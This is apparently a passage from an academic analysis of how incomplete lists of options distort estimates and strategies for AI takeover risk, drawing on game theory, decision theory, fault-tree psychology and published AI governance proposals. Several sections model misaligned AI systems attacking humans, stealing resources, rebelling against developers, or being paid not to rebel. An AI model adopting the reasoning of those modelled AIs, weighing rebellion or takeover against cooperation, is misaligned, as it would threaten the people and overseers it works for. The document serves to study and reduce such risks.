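The reply compares a world of many AIs with a world dominated by one. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligent AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. With a single AI, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. With many AIs, about 30% of them are aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives with roughly 30% of the resources. A risk-averse person would prefer the second world. The reply then lists reasons why that world might be worse: the AIs might fight, the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and the aligned ones might be weaker bargainers. Adding a story to the formula can only lower the estimated risk, but a government that tried to make the story happen could raise the actual risk.

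"AI Survival Stories" defends its original four stories as "conceptual engineering", the practice of designing concepts for a purpose instead of trying to discover the one correct set. It presents its divisions as useful for explanation and action, and as open to refinement by others. This is a good defence against the complaint that someone could have divided the futures differently. It does not help with the formula, because the product is too high if the stories leave out a substantial chance of survival, however useful the categories are.

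The authors agree with Dung that "in principle" they have only an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating the chance that a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the chance of each. There may be reasons you haven't thought of, so your answer is an upper bound on the chance that the friend will come. But it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason you had not listed.

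The comparison works for parties because a host can remember dozens of absences, the reasons for them, and how often a reason came as a surprise. But nobody has any experience of humanity surviving extremely powerful AI, or failing to, so the authors' confidence has to come from their general understanding of AI and society. The commentaries give some reason to doubt it. The authors had mentioned rival AIs in their original paper, but a critic had to persuade them that the case deserved its own story.

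The analogy also makes a small gap in the list look less important than it may be. Suppose the listed reasons give your friend a 20% chance of staying away, and 2% of all absences have some other cause. The chance that your friend will come falls only from 80% to about 79.6%. Now suppose the four survival stories account for 98% of humanity's total chance of survival. The moderate optimist puts survival by those stories at 93.75%, so the total is 93.75 / 0.98, or about 95.7%. Including the missing 2% therefore lowers the risk of destruction from 6.25% to about 4.3%, a drop of nearly a third.

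If the list misses just 1.3% of the total chance of survival, the moderate optimist's risk falls to 5%. The alignment fan starts with a risk of 21.6%, so the list would have to miss about 17.5% of the total chance of survival to bring that risk down to 5%. The list may well include most of the main ways to survive, but that supports the paper's 5% threshold only for people who already think the listed stories are fairly likely to fail.

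## When a missing option changes the recommendation

A missing survival story makes a forecast too pessimistic, but an option missing from a list of responses may do no harm, or it may lead someone into a war they could have avoided. The effect of a missing option depends on the rule the decision-maker follows and on whether anyone else is choosing too.

### What a single decision-maker can lose

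Suppose one government decides how humans respond and picks the option with the highest expected utility. It calculates each option's expected utility from that option's outcomes and the probabilities of the states. If adding an option doesn't change the existing options' outcomes or the probabilities, those options keep their values and therefore their order. The government can ignore the new option, so the highest expected utility available to it cannot fall.

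Leaving out an option loses something only if that option is better than the best one on the list, and the loss is the difference between them. This loss can't exceed the gap between the best conceivable outcome and the best listed option. If survival is all that matters, a missing option could add at most 0.1 to the chance of survival when the best listed option gives 0.9, but up to 0.7 when it gives 0.3. The potential loss is therefore largest when every option on the list looks bad.

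A government can use the same limit to decide whether to delay and keep looking. Suppose a month's search would lower the value of the best listed option by 0.02. To justify the delay, a government that starts from 0.9 needs more than a one-in-six chance of finding an option that guarantees survival, while one that starts from 0.3 needs more than a one-in-36 chance. Real discoveries will rarely guarantee survival, so both thresholds are minimums.

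All this assumes that the figures for the old options stay the same, but discovering a new option sometimes changes them. For example, a government might realise that it could bargain after seeing the AI systems offer terms to a neighbouring country. The offer also suggests that the AI systems fear a war, in which case resisting is worth more than the government thought. This news about the AI systems, rather than the longer list, may then change the ranking of the old options.

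A government also has to work with estimates. Suppose its best option gives a 0.9 chance of survival, and an adviser proposes another that he estimates at 0.95 but that really gives 0.6. The government switches, and its chance of survival falls by 0.3. Each new option is another opportunity for a mistake like this.

### A rule that depends on the list

Many people distrust any estimate of the probability of takeover, and they may prefer a decision rule that needs none, such as minimax regret. An option's regret in a state is how much less it yields there than the best available option. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

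In this example, the government first considers only A and B, and then someone adds C.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | | 10 |

Without C, the government's maximum regret is 5 if it chooses A (in state 2, where B would have yielded 5) and 6 if it chooses B (in state 1), so it chooses A. Adding C, which yields 12 in state 2, raises the regret in that state to 12 for A and 7 for B, so the government chooses B instead.

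Someone using this rule never chooses C, yet adding C changes their choice between A and B. An analyst using the rule therefore cannot dismiss a missing option by showing that nobody would pick it. By contrast, someone who maximises expected utility and gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 values A at 6, B at 4.4 and C at 4.8, so they choose A with or without C.

A reasonable defence of the switch is that C shows how much was at stake in state 2. But then the list has to include every available option, even the unattractive ones. An analyst could avoid this by measuring regret against the best conceivable outcome instead of the best available one. If that outcome is 12 in both states, the largest regrets are 12 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C, so the government chooses B whether or not C is on the list. When the best conceivable outcome is the same in every state, this method always chooses the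 option with the best worst case, which makes it much more cautious.

### When both sides choose

In a game, a missing option can matter more, because each side also responds to what it expects the other to do. Suppose humans and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other. Each gets 3 if both ignore and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. Like Salib and Goldstein's original game, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium.

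Now suppose an analyst realises that the two sides could also trade. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI systems: attack | AI systems: ignore | AI systems: trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: attack | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 0.5 |
| Humans: ignore | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Humans: trade | 0.5, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

Mutual trade is a second equilibrium, because a side that attacked its trading partner would get 4 instead of 5. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that tried to trade with an attacker would get 0.5 instead of 1. If humans expect the AI systems either to trade or to attack, humans should trade when the chance that the AI systems will trade is above one third. An analyst who left trade off the list would have told humans to attack in every case, and each side might have ended up with 1 instead of 5.

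The omission would have been harmless if trade were less profitable. If mutual trade gave each side 3.5, attacking a trader would still yield more than trading with one, and mutual attack would remain the only equilibrium.

Adding an option cannot make an old combination of choices stable. Mutual ignoring, for example, is not an equilibrium in the small game because each side would gain by attacking, and each can still attack in the larger game. Any new equilibrium must therefore involve the new option. But an old equilibrium can disappear if the new option is a better reply. Suppose the two sides can trade while keeping up their defences, which lowers the payoff from mutual trade from 5 to 4.5 but raises what a trader gets against an attacker to 1.5. Guarded trade then beats attack against both an attacker (1.5 to 1) and a guarded trader (4.5 to 4). Ignoring is never worthwhile, so mutual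 guarded trade is the only equilibrium, and mutual attack is no longer stable.

More options can also make everyone worse off. If each side can only ignore the other, each gets 3. If both gain the ability to attack, each ends up with 1. Neither would want to give up that ability alone, since it would then get 0, but both would benefit from giving it up together. This can't happen to a single decision-maker, who can ignore an unwelcome option, but in a game the other side may react to the option's existence.

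### Contracts between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein add trade to their own game. Besides the contract rights already mentioned, they would let AIs own property and sue. The contracts they have in mind are ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. They do not mean peace treaties, because if one side broke a treaty by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue.

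The result depends on courts that enforce these bargains. Salib and Goldstein show why with a game between a buyer and a seller. If both keep their word, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. Without a court, someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0, so both cheat. With a court that awards damages, each gets 2 if only one cheats, so each does better by keeping their word whatever the other does. Adding trade to the list without enforcement would only have given the two sides a new prisoner's dilemma.

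Trade also has to add more than a side could gain by attacking. In the original game, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and a lone attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, so trade must add more than 2,000. As an invented example, suppose each round of trade adds 100 and each side values a round at 0.96 times the one before it. The total is 100 / (1 − 0.96) = 2,500, which makes mutual trade worth 5,500 and therefore an equilibrium. If the factor is 0.94, the total is only about 1,667, so mutual trade is worth about 4,667 and attacking remains the dominant strategy.

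Salib and Goldstein say at one point that contract rights could make cooperation dominant. Their later description of the game as a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual aggression are both equilibria, is more accurate. With the 5,500 from the example, and assuming a trader who is attacked gets nothing, humans should trade only if they think the chance of an AI attack is below one third.

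Expectations therefore matter a great deal, and Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are strong enough to attack. Humans could force these AIs to work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intentions. Besides allowing trade, granting rights early means that humans move first and the AIs can see what they did.

Trade may also strengthen the AI side, and a game with a single choice between trading and attacking leaves out the option of trading first and attacking later. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights could make matters worse if it only delays a conflict and makes it more harmful to humans. Their remedies include a legal ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight, and ways to ensure that an attack would still hurt the AIs. For example, humans could build a system that would cripple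 the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would probably hurt AIs more than people. If this lowered the value of a lone attack from 5,000 to 4,000, mutual trade would be an equilibrium even with the factor of 0.94.

### Somewhere else to go

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that wants the zinc people produce and is too strong for any government to punish. If the two sides meet once, and the AI can only trade or steal, it steals. Thompson then makes three changes: people can flee to an area that a rival AI controls, the AI can "skim" (take little enough that people stay), and the game repeats indefinitely.

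Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it steals everything, *T* what it gets per period from skimming, and *s* what it can still take per period after people have fled. With a discount factor *δ* (delta), skimming forever is worth *T* / (1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*). The AI skims if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2. The AI skims if its discount factor is at least 0.5. At 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28.

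Nobody flees when the AI skims. The option of fleeing changes the AI's behaviour only because the AI expects people to flee if it steals. An analyst who deletes options that people would never use in practice could therefore get this game wrong.

Neither new option alone would have stopped the theft. Thompson assumes that the AI earns less from trade than it could still take after people fled. If the AI could not skim, it would steal at once and accept that people would leave. If it could skim but people could not flee and kept producing as before, it would steal everything in every period. An analyst who tested the two new options one at a time would have concluded that neither affected the AI's choice.

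Lower production can take the place of flight. In the next version of the model, people are trapped under a single AI, but those who lose everything produce less afterwards. The AI's income after a theft falls just as it did when people fled, and Thompson derives the same condition on *δ*. So the result depends on the AI's patience and on how much less it can take later, whatever the reason.

Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but an AI that expects its developers or a rival to replace it soon has little reason to care about later income. A 50% chance of replacement in each period would cut a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.45, and the AI in the example would steal. It would also steal, however patient it was, if machines could supply 7 per period once people were gone, since that is more than the 6 from skimming. Thompson replies that people may keep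 a comparative advantage in mundane work, because the AI's computing power has better uses. That would be a reason to keep people only if the AI had no better use for the land and energy they need.

In the last version, the AI has a single chance to take from humans. People can respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal, and the AI can pay them in advance to produce more. If trade is worth 6 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 4, the AI pays when it values a delayed gain at at least two thirds of an immediate one. Thompson concludes that some patience is enough for cooperation, even without alignment, equal strength or repeated dealings.

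This list of AI actions omits forced labour. If forced labour were worth 8 to the AI after the same delay, the AI would always prefer it to paying. Thompson discusses slavery, but as a form of long-term rule in which the owner benefits from keeping workers healthy and productive. An AI with only one chance to take from people has much less reason to keep them healthy.

Fleeing, skimming and advance payment do not prevent a takeover either. In each version the AI is already beyond human control, and the added options affect only how well people live under it.

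### Paying an AI not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, looks at an earlier stage, when an AI might still fail to take over. A misaligned AI that openly pursues its own goals can expect its developers to modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. The paper adds the option of paying the AI a wage as long as it cooperates and letting it spend the money on its own goals, subject to some vetting.

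This option makes little practical difference for a risk-neutral AI, which values resources in direct proportion to their amount. If the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and is certain that humans would keep their promise, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they would keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98%.

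The paper therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. Its main example is an AI whose utility from *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

The AI's utility, 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), can never exceed 1, however large *w* is, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth about 0.5. If the AI thinks humans will honour an offer of *x* dollars with probability 0.51, the offer is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01*x*)), which exceeds 0.5 once *x* reaches about $394.

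Goldstein's bargaining model already covered every division of the resources, including a wage. The new conclusion comes from the AI's attitude to risk and the condition that it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. About $81 is enough if the AI puts the chance of payment at 90%, but no sum is enough at 49%, because even an unlimited payment would be worth no more than 0.49 to it.

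The $394 wage raises the value of the AI's best option only from 0.5 to about 0.5001, but humans avoid a 50% chance of losing everything. So leaving an option off the list can be disastrous for one side even when the option is worth very little to the side that would choose it. An analyst predicting what an AI will do has to look for options that are only slightly better for the AI than the ones already listed.

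An overlooked option can also make the wage ineffective. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI in the main example would rather cooperate, but one ten times as risk-averse would steal. If stealing meant giving up its wage, even the AI in the main example would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $71 to a 51% chance of receiving $394. If it could steal $73 with the same chance of success, no wage would be high enough, because it values a 51% chance of any sum less than a 99% chance of $73.

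Making the AI more confident that it will be paid works much better than raising its pay. If the AI thinks payment is 95% likely, it will prefer a large enough wage to any theft of less than about $320, even one that is 99% likely to succeed. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers actually pay AIs, both during and after training, and set up communication channels on which they never make fake offers.

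An outsider could also hire the AI. If the AI gives its developers a 51% chance of paying and the outsider no more than 50%, it will choose $394 from its developers over the whole universe from the outsider. But if it put the outsider's chance of paying at 60%, about $180 from the outsider would be enough to beat the developers' $394.

Developers would also have to make the AI risk-averse, and its training would involve far smaller stakes than a takeover. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones. Nobody can safely test an AI with a real opportunity to take over. Even if the training worked, the wage would be little use against an AI that was almost sure of winning. An AI that put its chance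 of a successful rebellion at 99% would accept a wage only if it thought humans were even more likely than that to pay.

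## How much published and expert lists leave out

A missing option can matter a great deal or not at all, so it helps to know how often lists have gaps and how large the gaps are. Psychologists have measured this using lists they had removed entries from. For responses to AI takeover, we can compare published lists to see what each leaves out, since nobody has a full list to check them against.

### A car that will not start

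In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had seven branches: a weak battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants saw either the full diagram or one with three branches removed, and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Cars still fail for the reasons on the missing branches, so the estimate for "all other problems" should rise by whatever those branches would have received.

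| Participants | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | "All other", if nothing were overlooked | "All other", as people estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, vandalism | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Garage mechanics | Starting, ignition, vandalism | 6% | 44% | 22% |

In the first row, students added 6 points when they should have added 39, and mechanics added about 16 of the 38 they should have added. Both groups assigned most of the missing cases to the branches still on the page. For example, students put the battery's share at 43% instead of 26% when the first set of branches was removed.

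Dubé-Rioux and Russo later found the same effect among professionals in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). Russo and Kolzow examined three possible explanations for it in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People may fail to think of the missing causes, file them under a branch that remains (a dead starter motor can look like a battery problem), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

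Only the first of these explanations is a failure of imagination. The experiment exaggerates how much people overlook if they mostly put the missing causes under other headings. If they mostly trust the author, they are most likely to miss gaps in lists by respected experts.

The results suggest that analysts set their catch-alls too low, but not by how much. The mechanics' figure was about half what it should have been. If the same were true of someone who gives unlisted survival stories a 10% chance of saving humanity after the listed ones fail, the right figure would be 20%, which would lower the moderate optimist's risk to 5%. But the size of the error depends on how much is missing, and analysts, unlike the experimenters, don't know that.

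### Why more detail raises an estimate

The same experiment found that a branch seemed more important when people saw it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such effects. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one hypothesis and *s*(*B*) the support for its rival, the judged probability of *A* is

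*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Unpacking a category, which means naming some of its members, usually increases its support. If *A* is the same event as "*A*₁ or *A*₂", the theory requires

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

In one study, 120 Stanford undergraduates judged how likely various causes of death were. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. Splitting up unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%.

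Suppose an analyst's support for "one of the listed responses is best" is 90 and for "some other response is best" is 10, so the second claim has a probability of 10%. A colleague then mentions that humans might trade with AI systems or set rival systems against each other. If the analyst's support for the second claim doubles to 20, its probability rises to 20/110, or about 18%, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. The two probabilities add up to 100% before and after, so the analyst couldn't detect the change by checking their sum.

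Tversky and Koehler also found that people judge a hypothesis less probable when its alternative is unpacked into specific possibilities. An analyst who describes many routes to takeover in detail, and puts everything else under "humanity is fine", will therefore tend to estimate a higher risk than one who describes many ways to survive. The distortion is also stronger when people judge the probability of a single case, such as a takeover, than when they judge frequencies.

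Unpacking a category, or naming examples of it, doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, asked about events such as a businessman dealing with "a European country". In their data, naming typical examples made no difference, and naming unusual ones lowered the estimate, apparently because people then thought only of unusual cases. People could therefore give a catch-all category less weight if it mentions rescue by aliens than if it gives no examples.

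Support theory explains why people can give a vague catch-all entry too little weight, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which description leads to the right weight. An analyst who tries to correct this by describing the entry at length can give it too much.

### Thinking of things to do

Judging a list is a different task from drawing one up. The psychologist Charles Gettys led a three-year programme for the US Office of Naval Research on act generation, his term for the stage at which a decision-maker thinks of possible actions. In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987), he and his colleagues gave students realistic problems, such as a shortage of parking at their university. They compared each student's suggestions with a list pooled from everyone's and found that individual students missed many of the important options.

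*Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a report on experts, summarises several earlier studies in which college students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. Substantial cash rewards did not increase the number of ideas or improve their quality, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the main cause of the omissions.

The researchers pooled participants' ideas and could count an option as missing only if at least one participant had thought of it, so these studies probably understate how much people leave out.

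People also overlook some of their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found in *Generating Objectives* that participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant to them, and that these were about as important as the ones they had listed. Siebert and Keeney (2015) reported in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* that people who had their objectives in front of them came up with more and better options. They must already have had the knowledge to think of those options, so this kind of gap is less worrying than the one Kyle Stanford describes in science, where nobody had yet thought of the missing theory.

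### From students to specialists

Someone who spends months on a report about AI has far more time than these participants had, and can read the literature and send drafts to critics. A large team will also catch many options that individual members miss by chance. If each of ten people independently has a 30% chance of thinking of an option, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But if the option is foreign to their training and each has only a 1% chance, the team's chance falls to about 10%.

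The results on students are therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary options a specialist team would miss, but they don't show that the team would find unusual ones. The mechanics are a better comparison, and their expertise only partly protected them from overlooking causes. Mechanics also get feedback that takeover specialists lack, because a mechanic who overlooks a cause finds out when the car still won't start.

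The fault-tree experiment applies most directly to the people who read such lists. A minister who receives a table of four strategies is like a participant who receives a tree with branches removed. The minister hasn't spent months on the subject and has good reason to assume that the experts included what matters.

### Lists of what governments could do

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

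- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and probably use them to impose a long moratorium.
- **US National Project:** the US government races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** governments mostly leave decisions to AI companies, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** rival states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, or by doing so.

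An earlier analysis, which Barnett and Scher count among the work most similar to theirs, compares three strategies. In cooperative development, regulation helps trustworthy developers build safe AI and spread it widely as a defence. In strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance takes over its AI companies and races for a dominant position. The third strategy is a global moratorium.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reviews and rejects three proposals: hands-off, moratorium and monopoly. It then offers a Multipolar Strategy with three parts. The first is deterrence, in which any state that bids for dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping AI chips and dangerous AI systems from terrorists. The third is competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces.

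*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models a race between the United States and China. Its first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. A later version adds pre-emptive strikes, which make the situation less stable.

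Two other lists differ in kind. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by what they predict. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence can overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of it. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies recognisable. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), an older and longer survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, collects proposals for society as a whole, for constraining AI systems from outside and for designing them to be safe.

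The table groups the entries by what someone would actually do. A dash means that a list has no entry of that kind.

| Response | Barnett and Scher | Earlier analysis | Hendrycks and colleagues | Root | Amadori and colleagues (prediction that favours it) | Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop frontier AI by agreement | Off Switch and Halt | Global moratorium | Moratorium | – | Extinction | Relinquish the technology |
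| Race for sole control | US National Project | Strategic advantage | Monopoly | – | Dominance | "AI Nanny", loosely |
| Leave developers mostly alone | Light-Touch | – | Hands-off | – | Replacement | Do nothing |
| Sabotage rivals or threaten to | Threat of Sabotage | – | Deterrence | Sabotage, pre-emptive strike | Dominance or extinction | – |
| Develop AI under shared rules | Light-Touch, in part | Cooperative development | Nonproliferation, in part | Cooperation | – | Regulate research |
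| Compete without seeking a monopoly | – | – | Competitiveness | – | Replacement | – |
| Run one international project | Possible after a halt | – | Variant of monopoly | – | – | – |
| Give AI systems a legal and economic place | – | – | – | – | – | Integrate AI into society |
| Enhance human abilities | – | – | – | – | – | Enhance human abilities |
| Confine AI systems or design them to be safe | – | – | Nonproliferation, in part | – | – | External and internal constraints |

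(An "AI Nanny" would be a limited system that guards humanity until people are ready for stronger ones.)

### The same label for different plans

The first two rows refer to different plans, so they agree less than they appear to. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a moratorium as a voluntary pause. They think armed forces would want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and that any treaty without verification would be ineffective. Barnett and Scher's halt includes verification, mainly through close monitoring of the specialised chips that advanced AI requires. It may still fail, but the objection to a voluntary pause doesn't refute it, and rejecting every halt because of that objection would mean judging a type of option by a poor example.

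The same is true of the third row. Hendrycks and colleagues define "hands-off" as no restrictions, even on selling chips to adversaries. Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch allows governments to help companies protect their models from theft and to require some transparency. Someone could consistently reject "hands-off" and accept Light-Touch.

The lists also classify present policy differently. Barnett and Scher treat it as Light-Touch, whereas the earlier analysis classes reporting requirements and government safety institutes as the beginnings of cooperative development. Vitalik Buterin's "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that favour defence, comes under Light-Touch in Barnett and Scher's list but is a leading example of cooperative development in the earlier analysis.

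Some differences between lists are only in how finely authors divide the options, but these can matter too. Barnett and Scher separate building the capacity to halt AI development from actually halting it. They argue that people who see no need for a halt now could still support building this "off switch", which would also help against terrorism. If a list combines both under "moratorium", a reader who considers a moratorium unrealistic won't see the off switch as a separate option.

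At the other extreme, another RAND report models the whole race as a choice between accelerating and not accelerating the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. These two options cover every case, but "not accelerating" could mean a secure halt, a fragile pause or ordinary commercial progress.

One category on a list can also turn into another. A threat of sabotage works only if each state can see what its rivals are building and stop it in time. Barnett and Scher think this may require so much cooperation that the result would resemble an off switch.

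### Entries with no counterpart

The 2024 analysis drew on a literature review and conversations with experts, but it has no entry for sabotage. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that mutual sabotage already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If they are right, the 2024 list omitted the default outcome. Barnett and Scher made mutual sabotage one of their four scenarios the same year, and it is the equilibrium in Root's 2026 game.

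Newer lists also drop old entries. In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy included proposals to integrate AI systems into society through law and the economy. Bargains, contracts and wages for AI systems belong in that category, and earlier examples showed that adding them can change the outcome from war to peace. None of the newer lists has an entry for them. Hendrycks and colleagues do discuss laws for AI agents, but as constraints on what the agents may do.

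The newer authors have a reasonable excuse for this, because they ask how states should handle AI development. On that question, AI systems are what states are competing over or trying to stop. But an analyst who used one of these lists as a list of responses to takeover would compare only ways of dealing with other humans.

Human enhancement has also disappeared, probably because the newer authors expect dangerous AI within years or a few decades, too soon for enhancement to help. Safe design is missing because the earlier analysis treats the difficulty of aligning AI as a fact about the world that determines which strategy is best, and so doesn't list safe design as an option.

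Another recent proposal fits none of the rows well. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient, prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, and keep its long-term options open however the technology develops. They oppose trying either to win the race or to slow it. The plan overlaps with competitiveness and defensive acceleration, but neither of those aims to get through the transition without trying to control its pace. An analyst who considered only racing, halting or sabotage would have missed this proposal.

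Even as predictions, the doctrines also leave out a possible outcome. Suppose several countries build superintelligence at about the same time, all keep control of it, and it transforms their economies beyond recognition. Then no country dominates, humanity doesn't lose control, and the world changes more than the replacement doctrine allows. A government that expected this outcome might put most of its effort into treaties between AI powers.

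The same doctrine can also lead to different responses. A government that expects the first superintelligence to bring dominance could race to build it, sabotage whoever is ahead, or seek a ban that binds everyone. Amadori and colleagues say only that the doctrines will probably lead to different policy preferences, and they acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines.

Most of these lists are written for great powers, particularly the United States. Barnett and Scher say they hope to help the US national security community, and Root's only players are the United States and China. A small country with no frontier AI companies could join a halt, but it could do little on any of these lists by itself.

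### What the authors claim for their lists

None of these authors claims to have listed every response. Barnett and Scher call their four scenarios "illustrative in nature" and expect reality to mix and modify them. Hendrycks and colleagues say the three proposals they review have "gained prominence". The earlier analysis presents its three strategies as underlying most advocacy and research on AI governance. Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed what people had proposed by the time they wrote. The RAND games are complete only within their own models.

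MIRI's *Summary*, a restatement of Barnett and Scher's paper from April 2026, ends by calling a global halt the "only sufficient response". Rejecting three alternatives from an illustrative list of four cannot establish that. The claim needs an argument that also covers unlisted responses, and MIRI gives part of one when it argues that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so any path that leads to it soon is likely to end in catastrophe. If that is true, it rules out every response that allows superintelligence soon, listed or not. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how hard AI is to control, and the comparison of four scenarios adds little support.

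Barnett and Scher also rate their scenarios on four risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

("Bad lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.)

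The halt rates at least as well as every other scenario in every column, so it is the best entry on these ratings. A missing option could rate better only by reducing the risk of lock-in. But the ratings leave out how likely each scenario is to happen, and Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt would give humanity a 95% chance of survival, but an attempt to arrange one has only a 10% chance of success. An unlisted plan would give only a 70% chance of survival, but has a 60% chance of success. If either plan fails, the chance of survival is 50%. Trying for the halt then gives a survival chance of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 55%, while trying the unlisted plan gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 62%. A plan rated worse than the halt could therefore be the better one to pursue.

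Several teams arrived at similar lists, but they did not work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the lists are complete. Barnett and Scher took their sabotage scenario from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, and say they built their scenarios partly on other people's writing. Amadori and colleagues also cite *Superintelligence Strategy* repeatedly. Suppose any one team has a 30% chance of overlooking a given option. If four teams worked independently, the chance that all four would overlook it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If three of them started from the first team's list and added nothing, the chance is still 30%. The true figure is somewhere between these, and probably closer to 30% for options that nobody in this small field has written about.

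## How a list is tested against options outside it

Since agreement between teams proves little, an analyst who wants to check a list has to look for options that aren't on it. Any of several search methods can reveal a gap, but none can prove that a list of real responses to takeover is complete. One of them can prove completeness for a game with fixed rules.

### Trying to break the list with an example

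The simplest test is to ask someone for an option that seems to be missing, then check whether an existing category covers it, as critics of the survival stories did with rival AI systems. A category covers the option if the option fits the definition as written, and the category's estimated value and advice are still right for it.

Suppose an analyst lists three responses to a takeover attempt: resist, submit, or bargain, meaning agree with the AI systems on how to divide resources. The analyst values resisting at 0.4, as before, and bargaining at only 0.3, because the AI side might break the agreement. The analyst therefore advises resisting and not wasting time on offers.

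A critic then proposes a separate deal, in which humans would privately offer some of the AI systems a quarter of whatever the alliance wins if they change sides. Their help raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. War still destroys 20% of the resources, so the alliance can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them, and humans keep three quarters of that, or 0.48. If there is a 10% chance that no AI system accepts and humans have to fight alone, with an expected share of 0.4, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.472.

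The separate deal fits the definition of bargaining, but it is worth 0.472 instead of 0.3. That makes it better than resisting alone, so the advice against making offers is wrong for this deal. The list has a gap that matters, even though bargaining was on it. If the critic had instead proposed cutting undersea cables as well as power lines, the analyst could probably have filed the idea under resisting and changed nothing.

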